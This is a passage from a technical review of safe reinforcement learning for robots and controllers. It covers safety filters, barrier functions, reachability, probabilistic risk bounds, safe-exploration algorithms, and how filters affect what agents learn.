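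The bound is relative to the distribution from which the filter samples. A narrow gap between two obstacles may offer a perfectly safe route that random sequences almost never find. Park and colleagues therefore use a sampler that keeps several different groups of manoeuvres in play, and compared it with one that concentrates on a single group. They counted the starting positions at which a robot's filter intervened:

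| Samples | Several groups | One group |
|---|---|---|
| 379 | 4,717 | 5,794 |
| 757 | 4,672 | 5,730 |
| 7,569 | 4,549 | 5,601 |

Taking twenty times as many samples reduced interventions by less than 4 per cent, while switching to the better sampler reduced them by almost a fifth. In the same environment, the robot with the simpler sampler got stuck among the obstacles and never reached its goal.

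They then tested the filter on a learned controller that steered several simulated vehicles through a junction without traffic lights. In 100 test cases each with three, four and five vehicles, the controller alone caused collisions in 4, 12 and 15 cases. The filter prevented all collisions, but its intervention rates were 8, 21 and 38 per cent, so some interventions were unnecessary. Each decision required simulating 757 sequences of 67 steps, or about 50,000 predicted transitions.

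### Comparing the four methods

| Method | Needed in advance | Work per step | Conservatism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control barrier function | A valid function h | One condition on the next state | Often covers only part of the largest invariant set |
| Reachability value function | A model and a grid over all states | Look up a stored value | Close to the largest set, apart from grid errors |
| Shield | A finite model and a logical specification | Look up permitted actions | None for a finite system; large cells add caution |
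| Backup trajectory | A model and a small invariant set | Plan or simulate many steps | Depends on the horizon and the search |

Reachability is a strong choice for a machine with few state variables in fixed surroundings. For a larger system that can stop, backup trajectories are probably the easiest to justify, because the parked states form an obvious invariant set and the system does the remaining computation online. An aircraft cannot stop in flight, so it needs something like a holding circle, which takes more effort to verify.

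### Where the difficulty has gone

In the first three methods, the check still looks only one step ahead. The long-term reasoning happens earlier, when someone finds the set, and the check can't detect a mistake made there. Suppose the car's designer had used the textbook braking distance v²/2, which Derajić derives for a car that brakes continuously at a rate of at most 1. The car in the example moves a full step before its brakes take effect, so it needs v/2 more distance to stop. With the textbook formula, the filter would accept position 5 and speed 3, from which full braking ends at position 11. It would then approve braking to position 8 and speed 2, and would reject every action only once the car was there, too late to stop it in time.

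The set is also harder to find when there are several dangers, because the overlap of two invariant sets may not be invariant. A driver may be able to avoid a pedestrian by swerving left and a parked van by swerving right, but be unable to avoid both. Derajić's filter for moving obstacles combines a separate barrier for each one, so it can classify unsafe states as safe in such a case. It still collided less often in simulated crowds than a method that learned a joint safe set, possibly because the separate barriers were more accurate.

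When a robot explores an unfamiliar building, each new sensor reading can reveal an obstacle that shrinks its safe set. The robot is safe only if obstacles come into view while it can still avoid them. Derajić's simulated ground robot moved at a constant 1 metre per second, could not stop, and saw 3 metres ahead. It travelled 5 centimetres between updates and needed about 2 metres to turn away from a flat wall, which left roughly 1 metre to spare. An inside corner could use up that margin, and an obstacle appearing from behind a shelf could remove it entirely.

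### Learned barriers

Computing a new reachability solution for every sensor reading would take too long, so Derajić trained neural networks to predict the solutions. One design, ORN-CBF, builds some of the safety into the structure of the prediction. A state's true value can never exceed its present margin, because the margin may shrink later but the worst moment can't be better than now. The network therefore predicts only a correction r, which its output layer forces to be positive, and the filter uses

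h = distance to the nearest obstacle − r.

For the car, r would be the braking distance. The filter can never classify a state inside a mapped obstacle as safe, however badly the network predicts r. But if the network predicts too short a braking distance, the filter can classify a state as safe when the car is about to hit the wall.

In October 2026 Derajić reported tests on a real delivery robot that moved at constant speed among obstacles. The tests used networks trained only on simulated warehouses. A planner that considered only the distance to obstacles completed two of ten courses. A planner with a distance-based barrier completed four, and one with a learned safe set for the end of its plan completed seven. The distance-only planner completed all ten when ORN-CBF corrected its commands 200 times a second.

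The barrier value briefly turned negative in some of these runs, which means the robot had left the set the filter was meant to keep it in and the induction proof no longer guaranteed its safety. It didn't collide, because the software treated obstacles as slightly larger than they were and the filter quickly steered the robot back. The filter could keep working because its safety condition was soft, meaning the filter could violate it, with a penalty, when no action seemed to satisfy it.

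Ten successes in ten trials also don't show that a robot is reliable, because one that fails on 20 per cent of courses would complete ten in a row about 11 per cent of the time. A larger simulated test, with a quadrotor in a forest, gives a better idea of reliability. ORN-CBF succeeded in 91.5 per cent of 200 scenarios, compared with 58.5 per cent for a barrier designed by hand. With trees of unfamiliar sizes, the figures were 90.5 and 45 per cent. The failures included runs in which the quadrotor stayed safe but ran out of time.

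Derajić's method for larger systems, VertexCBF, needs no grid. It estimates the values of sampled states by searching through sequences of extreme actions, such as full braking or full steering, because the best evasive action in the systems it covers is always an extreme one. The network learns from these estimates and from the equation that the true value function satisfies. The estimates are needed because a constant function can also satisfy the equation without distinguishing safe states from unsafe ones.

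Derajić tested this on 15 simulated systems with 2 to 13 state variables. Starting from states that the network classified as safe, Derajić simulated each system under the network's policy and counted how often it left the constraint set. The average rate was below 1.2 per cent on every system. When the estimates came from ordinary sampled actions instead, the rate for a landing rocket was 56 per cent, and for three other systems the network classified no state as safe. The extreme actions matter most for unstable systems, such as a rocket or pendulum, which may recover only if the controller applies full thrust or torque early.

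A rate of 1 per cent is impressive for a system with 13 variables, but it doesn't make the set invariant. The simulations had a limited length and did not use the filter that a robot would run. The rate is also an average over randomly chosen states. If the misclassified states and the highest rewards both lie near the boundary, an agent may visit those states much more often than random sampling would.

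### Learned estimates of future risk

Other researchers learn from the outcomes of past runs instead of using a reachability solution. To train their receding-horizon safety critic (October 2026), Ju and colleagues label each state of a simulated four-legged robot 1 if the robot stayed up for the next H steps and 0 if it fell. Falls further in the future get less weight in training because they depend more on what happened in between. As the robot improves, it falls less often, so the researchers store falls separately and keep replaying them to keep the networks able to recognize dangerous states.

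Training also encourages the estimate to behave like a barrier function. Several networks make separate estimates, and the filter relies on the more pessimistic ones. If the proposed action falls short of the barrier condition by an amount d, the filter adds the correction

d·g / (g·g + σ²/λ),

where g is the effect of each control on the safety estimate, σ measures how much the networks disagree, and λ is a penalty for leaving the condition unmet. When the networks agree completely, this is the same smallest correction that Dalal and colleagues' safety layer makes. When they disagree, the correction is smaller. If g·g and σ²/λ are both 1, for example, the filter makes up only half the shortfall. A worst-case check does the opposite and demands a larger margin when it knows less. The softer rule avoids violent corrections based on unreliable estimates, but it gives up the guarantee where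 the robot is in unfamiliar territory.

A finite horizon also breaks the induction, because a state from which the robot stays up for 25 steps may lead only to states from which it stays up for 24. With a horizon of one step, for example, the car at position 6 and speed 3 would count as safe, because it doesn't pass the wall until the second step.

*Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (Hao, Liu and Xu, November 2026) avoids a fixed horizon. In its simplest form, the paper's risk function gives a state the value γ^N, where N is the number of steps until the current policy first violates the specification and γ is slightly less than 1. A state that already violates the specification has a risk of 1, and a state from which the policy never violates it has a risk of 0. For a deterministic system and policy, the zero-risk states form an invariant set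 under that policy, because a state from which no violation ever follows can only lead to another such state.

The learned version loses this exactness. Hao and colleagues smooth the function so that a network can learn it, which gives even perfectly safe states a small positive risk. They therefore accept all states below a small threshold instead of only those at zero. This can include states that lead to distant violations. With γ = 0.99 and a threshold of 0.01, for example, a state 459 steps away from a violation is accepted as safe.

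They tested the method on an emergency-braking problem for which they could calculate the true boundary of the safe set. The learned boundary followed the true one over most of the state space. The trained policy met the limits from every state they evaluated, and it performed on average 1.05 per cent below the best possible. The safe set depends on the policy, so a state may count as unsafe only because the current policy brakes too late.

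### Keeping a guarantee with a learned set

An error bound for a learned value function is not enough by itself to restore the proof. Suppose every learned value for the car is within 0.6 of the true one. At position 9 and speed 1, the car must brake. Braking leads to position 10 and speed 0, with a true value of 0, and coasting leads to position 10 and speed 1, with a true value of −1. The learned values of these two states could be −0.6 and −0.4. Neither action would then pass the check, and a filter that falls back on the action with the higher learned value would choose coasting and let the car hit the wall.

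A margin helps only with a reliable fallback. If the filter accepts a next state only when its learned value is at least 0.6, the true value is at least 0, so the car can still stop from every state the filter accepts. But at some point the network may underestimate every action, so that none passes. If the controller then brakes according to the exact rule, the car stays inside its true stopping set and the induction holds. Without such a rule, the margin only delays the point at which the controller has to rely on the network's estimates.

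Bounding a network's error over every state is difficult, and Derajić leaves it to future work, suggesting sampled simulations and formal verification of the network. Park and colleagues' filter doesn't need such a bound. It can take proposals from any learned controller and use any method to search for backups, because it simulates each backup with the known dynamics before relying on it. An error in the learned part then delays the vehicles, while their safety depends on the dynamics model and on their ability to stop.

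## What the probabilities cover and what must be known in advance

Park and colleagues' filter can guarantee safety with certainty because it assumes known dynamics and no random disturbances. A controller that learns from noisy data cannot make either assumption, so its guarantee usually holds only with some probability. That probability has to account for the risk that the true model may lie outside the uncertainty set, and for the risk that an unusually large disturbance may cause a violation even when the set contains the true model.

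### How risk adds up

Suppose a cooling controller makes one decision every five minutes and accepts a 0.1 per cent chance at each step that noise pushes the room over its limit. If the steps are independent and each carries the full risk, the chance of at least one violation in 1,000 steps, or about three and a half days, is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, which is about 63 per cent.

To keep the total risk below 5 per cent, the union bound limits the risk at each of the 1,000 steps to 0.005 per cent. This works even if the steps are not independent. If they are independent, the exact limit is 0.0051 per cent, so the union bound is only slightly stricter than necessary.

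Under Gaussian noise, the stricter limit raises the safety margin only from 3.09 to 3.89 standard deviations. Keeping the risk below 5 per cent for a year would require a margin of 4.9. Noise that large should occur about once in 20 years of five-minute steps, so few plants could have the records to confirm that their noise is still Gaussian that far from the mean. Over unlimited time, any fixed risk per independent step eventually produces a violation. A permanent guarantee needs noise with a known maximum, or a risk per step that shrinks fast enough for the total to stay small.

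The risk of a wrong model does not build up in this way, because a 95 per cent uncertainty set contains the true model either at every step or at none. If the set excludes the true model, the check may fail repeatedly. A company with 100 plants, each with its own data, should expect about five to have a set that excludes the true model, and those plants could overheat repeatedly.

This assumes that each plant's controller computes its set once. A controller that computes a new 95 per cent set after every trial has a new chance of excluding the true model each time. The Gaussian-process bound that Berkenkamp and colleagues proved avoids this problem because it holds for any number of trials at once. The designer can then add the risk of excluding the true model to the risk from noise. Allowing 2.5 per cent for the model and 2.5 per cent for noise over 1,000 steps gives each step a noise risk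 of 0.0025 per cent.

### Why the first step needs prior knowledge

No method can guarantee safety from the first step without knowing anything about the system. The argument has three premises:

1. Before the first trial, the agent has no data about this system.
2. The agent must take some action, and leaving the controls alone counts as one.
3. For every action, some possible model makes that action the only safe one.

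Each action the agent could pick is unsafe under some model that the agent cannot rule out. Choosing at random doesn't help much. With ten actions, at least one is chosen with a probability of 10 per cent or less, and if that is the only safe one, the agent commits a violation at least 90 per cent of the time.

Using data from a simulator or a similar machine avoids the first premise only if someone assumes that the two systems behave alike. A robot that can safely stay switched off avoids the second only because its designer already knows a safe action. The argument therefore depends on the third premise, which states what it means to know nothing. Any method that is safe from the start must reject that premise by assuming something about the system. *ActSafe* (As et al., 2024) accepts this and calls ensuring safety without prior knowledge "unrealistic".

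Ray, Nakahira and Kar (2024), in *Sample-Optimal Zero-Violation Safety For Continuous Control*, prove a related limit for systems that move continuously. If a controller sees only the current state and doesn't know the drift, which is how the system would move without control, no policy can guarantee zero violations. This holds even if the controller knows exactly what its controls do. In a room at exactly 30 degrees, for example, the servers might be producing more heat than the chosen cooling level removes.

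A very short history can be enough. Suppose the room was warming by 0.5 degrees a minute at cooling level 1, and each extra unit of cooling removes between 0.5 and 1.5 degrees a minute. Raising the level by slightly more than 1 is then certain to stop the rise, even though the controller doesn't know how much heat the servers produce. Ray and colleagues prove that this works in general if the controller knows the direction in which each control pushes the state and a range for its strength.

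Their theorem also requires enough controls to push the state in every direction immediately. This excludes the car that hit the wall, because no control changes its position immediately. The theorem assumes no noise and does not limit how strong the controls can be, so a real actuator might be too weak to make the correction.

### What designers assume instead

| What the designer supplies | Example | How it could be wrong |
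|---|---|---|
| A nominal safe action | A cooling setting that has always worked | The heat load exceeds any in the records |
| An initial safe set | Flat ground around a rover | The ground is soft |
| Smoothness | A limit on how much similar actions can differ | A pump cuts out above a certain pressure |
| A safe starting policy | A slow but careful driving policy | The track is wet |
| An emergency stop | A reset to the starting state | The system is an aircraft in flight |

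To explore safely, a method needs both a safe start and a rule for generalising from it, such as smoothness or a linear model. Smoothness only relates the result of one action to the results of others, so it cannot supply a safe first trial. The other assumptions give the agent somewhere to start, but no way to determine which new actions are safe.

### Accepting limited harm

When no safe action is known, the agent can still limit the harm it does while finding one. *Learning to be safe, in finite time* (Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada, 2020) studies actions that each do damage with a fixed but unknown probability. Each trial shows only whether damage occurred. *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) extends the idea to systems whose state changes.

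If no risk of damage is acceptable, the agent discards an action the first time it does damage. The agent never discards a safe action, and it tries an action with damage probability p an average of 1/p times before discarding it. Suppose three of ten actions are unsafe, each with a damage probability of 5 per cent. The agent tries each of the three 20 times on average. Its expected exposure, the number of trials of unsafe actions, is 60, but only three of those trials do damage.

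If the agent chooses evenly among the remaining actions, it needs about 317 trials on average to find all three. The simplified formula in the 2021 theorem gives 254. This is too low because the formula uses ln(M + 1) as an upper limit on the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/M, which is actually larger. Here M is the number of unsafe actions.

If some risk is acceptable, one incident proves little. The agent then uses a sequential probability ratio test, a method that Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. Let μ be the highest acceptable damage probability and ε a chosen slack. Each action starts with a score of zero. Damage adds

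ln( μ / (μ − ε) ),

and a trial without damage adds ln((1 − μ)/(1 − μ + ε)), which is negative. The agent discards the action when its score reaches ln(1/α), where α is the chance it accepts of discarding a sufficiently safe action.

With μ = 10 per cent, ε = 5 percentage points and α = 5 per cent, each incident adds 0.693, each safe trial subtracts 0.054, and the threshold is 3.00. Five incidents in a row are therefore enough to discard an action.

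The score is the logarithm of the probability of the results at a damage probability of 10 per cent divided by their probability at 5 per cent. Any sequence of results that reaches the threshold is at least 20 times as likely at 10 per cent as at 5 per cent. The total probability of all such sequences is at most 1 at 10 per cent, so it is at most 1/20 at 5 per cent. If an action's damage probability is 5 per cent or less, the agent therefore has at least a 95 per cent chance of keeping it, however long it continues.

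Both papers prove that the test eventually discards every unsafe action with probability one, and that the expected number of trials is finite. They give an upper limit of 1 + ln(1/α)/D, where D is the average rise in score per trial at a damage probability of μ. This limit is too low, because the last incident can push the score well past the threshold. As ε approaches μ, the formula falls to a single trial, although the agent still has to wait for the first incident, which takes 1/μ trials on average. Allowing for the last jump gives

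expected trials ≤ [ ln(1/α) + ln(μ/(μ − ε)) ] / D.

With μ = 10 per cent, the corrected formula gives these limits:

| Slack ε | α | Expected trials per unsafe action, at most | Safe actions kept, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 20% | 112 | 80% of those at or below 5% damage |
| 5 points | 5% | 179 | 95% of those at or below 5% damage |
| 5 points | 1% | 257 | 99% of those at or below 5% damage |
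| 2 points | 5% | 1,271 | 95% of those at or below 8% damage |

Reducing exposure makes the agent discard more safe actions, especially those whose damage probability is just below the limit. With a slack of 5 points, any action that does damage more than about 7.2 per cent of the time has a score that rises on average, so the agent will eventually discard it, even though up to 10 per cent is acceptable. Castellano and colleagues found the same trade-off in simulations with 1,000 actions whose damage probabilities ranged from 0 to 20 per cent.

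An action can also do harm much later, by leading to a state with no safe action. The 2021 algorithm therefore marks an action as unsafe in a given state if it does damage or leads to a state where every action is already marked. This is the elimination that builds a shield, but the agent learns from damage instead of from a model. The expected number of trials is at most

(L + 1) · (N/ρ) · ln(N + 1),

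where N is the number of state–action pairs, ρ the smallest nonzero transition probability and L the longest delay before damage can appear. With 20 states, 4 actions, ρ = 0.1 and L = 2, this is about 10,500.

The theorem assumes the agent can start a trial from any state it chooses. In a simulated navigation task, the researchers instead ran two million episodes from random starting states to learn which actions were unsafe. An agent with this knowledge reached its goal in all 100 test runs at every stage of training, while an ordinary agent reached it in 49 after 20,000 training episodes. The comparison does not count collisions during the earlier two million episodes.

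The agent can't determine whether it has found every unsafe action unless someone specifies the smallest damage probability an unsafe action can have. After 1,000 trials of an action without damage, its true damage probability could still be as high as 0.3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The method suits damage that is cheap and repairable, such as a rejected part on a production line, but is useless if the first incident destroys the machine.

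### Three ways to explore from a safe start

ActSafe (ICLR 2025) starts with a set of policies already known to be safe, perhaps from a simulator or recorded demonstrations. For a fixed number of episodes, it ignores the reward and runs the policy whose path it can predict least accurately, choosing only from policies whose expected cost is certain to stay within the limit. The new data shrink the uncertainty set, so more policies qualify as safe. After these episodes, it starts optimizing for the reward.

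As and colleagues assume Gaussian noise, Lipschitz bounds on the dynamics and the cost, and a known bound on the RKHS norm of the dynamics. They prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode. The final policy also earns within ε of the best reward available in the safe set that the agent can reach, provided that the number n of exploratory episodes satisfies

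n / (γ·β⁴) ≥ c·(E + 1)·T⁶ / ε².

Here E is the number of times the safe set must expand, T is the episode length, c collects the remaining constants, and γ and β come from the Gaussian-process bound. Doubling T multiplies the right-hand side by 64, so the theorem proves that learning ends but gives little idea of when.

ActSafe incurred no safety costs in ten episodes each on a simulated pendulum and a cart-pole. A version that relied on the average prediction did incur them, though it later earned a higher reward. For robots navigating by camera images, the researchers replaced the Gaussian process with an ensemble of neural networks. ActSafe violated its limits much less than other methods, but the count excluded an initial 200,000 steps of data collection, during which violations carried no penalty. The researchers say that safety would be impractical with an untrained network and no other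 prior knowledge.

ActSafe also needs a reset before each episode. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) removes the resets and requires the specification to hold at every step. The agent starts in an invariant set, and a known policy can keep it there under every possible model. It must also be able to steer between any two states in this set. Each plan must meet the specification under every possible model and end in the invariant set. Under at least one model, the plan must also pass through a state where predictions are uncertain.

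The agent may not reach that state, because the model used to plan the route may be wrong. In that case, it still learns about the dynamics from the difference between its real path and the predicted one.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the agent never violates the specification, and exploration ends after a finite number of rounds. The noise has a known maximum, so a single δ covers the whole run. By the end, the agent can confirm that a policy is safe if it meets the limits with some margin and is connected to the starting policies through other safe ones. The agent cannot discover safe policies that it could reach only by trying unsafe ones.

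The margin must be at least a certain multiple of the noise, and it can grow quickly with the length of the plan. If each step can multiply an error by 1.2, a new error of 0.001 at every step can add up to about 0.19 after 20 steps.

The practical algorithm, SageDynX, explores only where better knowledge might improve the reward. It plans a route back to the invariant set but doesn't have to take it, and can make a new plan after each informative measurement. Simulations of a drone and a racing car compared SageDynX with one method that did not learn and another that finished exploring before it attempted the task. SageDynX's total deviation from the path of a controller that knew the dynamics was about a tenth of theirs.

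*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) presents SOOPER, which keeps a safe but mediocre policy as a fallback throughout learning. Before each action, SOOPER adds the cost so far in the episode to a cautious estimate of the cost of taking that action and then following the fallback. With a limit of 10, a cost so far of 6 and no discounting, the agent may take the action if the estimate is 3.5, but the fallback takes over if it is 4.2.

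When the agent trains in its learned model, the episode ends wherever the fallback would take over, and the agent receives a cautious estimate of the reward the fallback would have earned. It therefore learns to avoid the fallback when it can safely do better.

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected discounted cost stays within the limit in every episode. Their assumptions are similar to ActSafe's, but the fallback must also have an expected future cost no higher than the best policy's in every state. This requirement is demanding because the learning agent may enter states that the fallback would have avoided, and the fallback must be able to take over there.

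Regret is the total reward lost while learning, compared with always using the best safe policy. Over N episodes, it grows no faster than Γ^(7/2)·√N, where Γ measures how much the data could reveal about the dynamics. The average loss per episode is guaranteed to shrink towards zero only if Γ grows more slowly than the seventh root of N, which requires very smooth dynamics.

SOOPER stayed within its limits on all five simulated tasks in which the fallback had trained under different dynamics. The researchers then ran it on a real remote-controlled race car that had to get past three tyres. In five repetitions, the car roughly doubled the fallback's reward without exceeding the cost limit. As in the camera tests of ActSafe, neural networks estimated the uncertainty, so the experiment did not meet the theorem's conditions.

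| Algorithm | What the guarantee covers | Safe start | Resets needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ActSafe | Expected cost of each episode | A set of safe policies | Yes |
| SageDynX | Every step | An invariant set and a policy that stays in it | No |
| SOOPER | Expected discounted cost of each episode | A safe fallback for every state | Yes |

Only SageDynX has the right kind of guarantee for a machine that must never cross a limit, and its evidence so far comes from simulation. Wendl and colleagues list high-probability limits on particular states and learning without resets as future work.

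### The price of a limit at every step

In a linear system without noise, Ahmadi and colleagues showed that safety adds no trials as long as safe learning is possible. Less is known about noisy, nonlinear systems. For very smooth dynamics with n state variables, Prajapat and colleagues prove that any algorithm that comes within ε of the best reward needs a number of samples that grows at least as fast as

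(1/ε²) · (ln(1/ε))^(n/2).

The paper's upper bound has an exponent of 2n, compared with n/2 in the lower bound. With four state variables and ε = 0.01, the logarithmic factor is about 21 in the lower bound and about 200,000 in the upper one, so the number of samples needed remains very uncertain. The lower bound also comes from a special case where the difficulty is finding the best action. It therefore doesn't show how many of the samples are due to the safety requirement.

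*Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (Zuo, Stradi and colleagues, October 2026) studies systems with a finite number of states. The average cost of each action must stay below a threshold, and every state the action can lead to must also have a safe action. The agent knows no safe policy at the start, so some violations are unavoidable. The total amount by which average costs exceed the threshold grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes, so a hundred times as many episodes produce roughly ten times as much violation. If every action over the threshold exceeds it by at least some fixed amount, the total grows only logarithmically, or as a power of the logarithm.

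Regret comes partly from random variation in the reward and partly from the difficulty of recognising unsafe actions. An action whose average cost is 0.1 over the threshold has a difficulty of 1/0.1² = 100. If another action is unsafe only because it has a 1 per cent chance of leading to a state where that first action is the only one available, its difficulty is 100/0.01 = 10,000. The paper's lower bound shows that no algorithm can entirely avoid either part of the regret.

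Limits can also make learning easier. When they exclude actions with unpredictable results, the rewards of the remaining policies may vary less, so the agent needs fewer trials to compare them. But low variation in the observed costs does not show that an action is safe. Suppose an action has a 2 per cent chance of a cost of 1 and otherwise has zero cost, and the threshold is 0.01. There is a 36 per cent chance that 50 trials will all show zero cost. Zuo and colleagues therefore use the variation in rewards to speed up learning, but not the variation in costs.

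### When the assumptions fail in use

The cooling controller calculated from its first two trials that each unit of cooling removes at least 0.89 degrees, so at 29 degrees it permits a level of 1.24. If those trials took place at night, and warmer cooling water in the afternoon means each unit removes only 0.6 degrees, the room would reach 30.4 degrees at that level under the largest upward disturbance. The water temperature is part of the system's state, but the controller doesn't measure it. More trials at night would only increase the confidence it assigns to the wrong range.

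A gradual change, such as a filter clogging over several months, causes the same problem. Set membership makes it worse by permanently excluding models that no longer fit the data, even if they later become true. The designer can widen the uncertainty set over time by the largest change that seems plausible, but the controller then needs regular trials to narrow it again. Ray and colleagues' correction handles change better because it uses only the most recent measurements, though it needs strong, fast controls.

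Both problems may show up as readings outside the predicted range, so an alarm for such readings is easy to add and worth having, even if it sometimes goes off too late.

Miscalibrated confidence is harder to notice. A designer can check whether 99 per cent intervals contain about 99 per cent of new results, but this tests average coverage, while the agent looks for the best permitted action. If 100 unsafe actions each have an independent 1 per cent chance of passing the check by mistake, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one does. If unsafe actions also bring more reward, perhaps because less cooling saves energy, the agent will tend to choose the ones that passed by mistake. Calibration tests should therefore include the actions a reward-seeking agent would choose, not only random ones.

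A guarantee can also hold while the system causes harm that the specification leaves out. A limit of 30 degrees at one sensor doesn't protect a server in a hot corner, and it permits cooling so strong that water condenses on the equipment. Wendl and colleagues argue that separating costs from rewards prevents an agent from getting more reward through harmful behaviour, but this is true only of harm that the cost function records. The guarantee doesn't cover other harm, whatever the value of δ, and a better temperature model would not reveal the condensation.

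## How the restriction changes what the agent learns

When a safety filter replaces an action the agent proposed, the learning algorithm has to credit the result to either the proposed action or the one carried out. This choice affects what the agent learns to propose, and therefore what happens if someone later removes the filter. It doesn't affect safety while the filter is running, because the filter checks every action either way.

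### Which action gets the credit

Suppose the agent in the cooling room has only two actions, off (level 0) and full cooling (level 4), and its reward is the negative of the level applied. At 25 degrees, both actions pass the check, and off is better because it saves energy. At 29 degrees, off fails the check, so the filter replaces it with full cooling.

If the algorithm credits the proposed action, both proposals at 29 degrees earn −4 and lead to the same next temperature, so the agent doesn't learn to prefer full cooling. It will probably propose "off", because a neural network tends to apply what it learned at 25 degrees to 29 degrees. This does no harm during training, but without the filter the room would reach 31 degrees in a single step.

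Crediting the executed action doesn't by itself stop the agent from choosing off at 29 degrees. As data come in, the estimated value of full cooling at that temperature falls to −4 or below. The estimate for off is never corrected, because the system never carries out off there. If both estimates start at 0, off continues to look better. Algorithms such as PPO also assume that the policy itself chose the action they learn from, so they can't simply substitute the executed one.

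A small penalty for each correction breaks the tie. With a penalty of 1 point, at 29 degrees proposing "off" earns −5 and proposing full cooling earns −4, so the agent learns to cool.

Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call the underlying problem action aliasing, in which many proposals lead to the same executed action and therefore the same result. With continuous cooling levels and the original uncertainty about b, the filter at 29 degrees turns every proposal from 0 to 2.2 into 2.2, so a proposal of 2.1 looks no better to the agent than a proposal of 0.

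A designer can also make the filter part of the policy and differentiate through the correction. *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a paper from 2025, writes this as a chain rule. In its simplest form, the effect of the proposal on the reward is

(effect of the executed action on the reward) × (effect of the proposal on the executed action).

For any proposal below 2.2, the second factor is zero, so the agent gets no signal to move towards the permitted range. With several controls, the signal disappears only in the direction that crosses the boundary of the permitted actions, and the agent can still learn which way to move along that boundary.

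One remedy is to use a ray mask, one of the two corrections in the paper, which shrinks the whole range of actions towards a safe centre. With a centre of 3.1, it would turn level 0 into 2.2 and level 1 into about 2.5, so different proposals would have different results. But it would also change safe proposals, turning 2.5 into about 2.9.

Markgraf and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, the best achievable value is the same whether the filter is treated as part of the environment or part of the policy. The two approaches differ in how easily the agent reaches that value. In their experiments, aliasing did more damage when the filter was part of the policy and the algorithm differentiated through it. With suitable remedies, such as a penalty that grows with the size of the correction, this approach matched or outperformed the other on a range of tasks, but it takes more computation.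 Treating the filter as part of the environment leaves the learning algorithm unchanged, so crediting the proposed action and penalising the correction seems a sensible place to start.

### Training an agent to do without the filter

Agents can come to rely on their safety filters. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) trained simulated robots to share a space while a filter prevented collisions. When they removed the filter from robots trained with SAC, a standard algorithm, 98 per cent of episodes ended in a collision. The filter had hidden the consequences of unsafe proposals. It had also kept near-collisions out of the training data, so the robots had little experience of the states where mistakes matter most.

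*CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) combines a filter with a reward term during training so that the finished policy can run without the filter. The filter uses a control barrier function h and makes the smallest change to the proposed velocity that satisfies the barrier condition. Because there is only one condition, a short formula gives this change, much as in the safety layer of Dalal and colleagues, which saves computation when 4,096 simulated robots train at once.

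The reward term has two parts. One subtracts the amount by which the proposal breaks the barrier condition. The other is

exp(−d²/σ²) − 1,

where d is the distance between the proposed and the executed velocity and σ sets the scale. It is zero when the filter changes nothing and approaches −1 for large corrections. The agent is therefore always better off proposing what the filter would have done.

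The researchers tested each part separately on a navigation task with randomly placed obstacles. These are the success rates in 1,000 test environments:

| Training | With filter at run time | Without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and reward term | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Reward term only | Not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | Not tested | 51.4% |

Once the filter was removed, an agent trained with only the filter did worse than one that had received no safety training. The reward term accounts for nearly all the safety that remained, since adding the filter raised the success rate by less than a percentage point, which could be chance. The filter did prevent violations during training and make learning faster. When the researchers trained and tested the agents with random disturbances to their movement, combining the filter with the reward term also produced a higher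 success rate, at 91.7 per cent compared with 87.6 for the reward term alone.

Even the best policy was less safe without a filter, failing in about 7 per cent of runs instead of 1 per cent. Yang and colleagues accept this because a humanoid robot's limited computing power and noisy estimates of its own position make a filter hard to run.

They tested the method on a Unitree G1 humanoid with a policy trained entirely in simulation. The robot steered around obstacles even when its velocity command pointed straight at them. For stairs, h was the distance between the swinging foot and the next riser. Without sensing the terrain, the robot climbed wooden stairs with 14-centimetre risers and concrete stairs outdoors. It also went up and down steps 30 centimetres high. With a policy trained without the barrier terms, it caught its feet on these steps and stumbled. The paper gives no success rates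 for these tests, so they show that the policy can transfer to a real robot but not how often it would fail.

Gadipudi and colleagues found that the combined approach works less well for teams. In their own tests of CBF-RL without a filter, collisions occurred in at most 4 per cent of episodes with one robot, but in up to 67.3 per cent with three. Their alternative learns only from executed actions, using an algorithm that never relies on value estimates for actions missing from the data. To fill the gap the filter leaves in the data, they generate artificial states in which robots are about to collide, so that no robot has to enter them. They then train the policy to copy the filter's output in those states.

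When each robot sensed only its surroundings, the resulting policies led to no collisions in 1,800 episodes with up to three robots. When each robot could see the whole scene, they collided in up to 8.3 per cent of episodes. A policy trained with three robots avoided all collisions in teams of up to eight, and the researchers flew up to five small quadrotors at once without a filter.

They also proved a limit on how far imperfect copying can take a robot past its safety margin. Suppose a robot controls its velocity directly, starts in the safe set, and follows a policy that never breaks the barrier condition by more than e. It then never crosses the margin by more than e/α, where α is the barrier's gain. With e = 0.1 metres per second and α = 2 per second, that is 5 centimetres, however long the robot runs. But this guarantee requires a limit on the largest error, and training only makes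 the average error small.

### Keeping the filter in place

If the filter stays in place, the agent's reliance on it is much less of a problem. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, published in 2025, proves that an agent trained with an ideal filter eventually performs as well as one optimised directly under the safety constraints. An ideal filter blocks every unsafe action and interferes as little as possible. A filter built from a large uncertainty set also blocks safe actions, so the agent can't learn a policy that needs them.

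An agent can also adapt to its filter without a safety term in the reward. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses the same filter during and after training, so the policy learns tactics that avoid needless overrides. *FAITH* (2026) likewise leaves safety out of the task reward and lets the policy learn from the results of the filter's interventions.

Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *GUARDIAN*, separate safety from learning more strictly. Their learner pursues reward without any constraint. A component called the Guardian replaces each forbidden action the learner proposes with the nearest one that a given set of rules allows, and the learner's data include only the executed actions. When estimating a state's value, the algorithm considers only the actions allowed there, which the researchers call a guarded backup.

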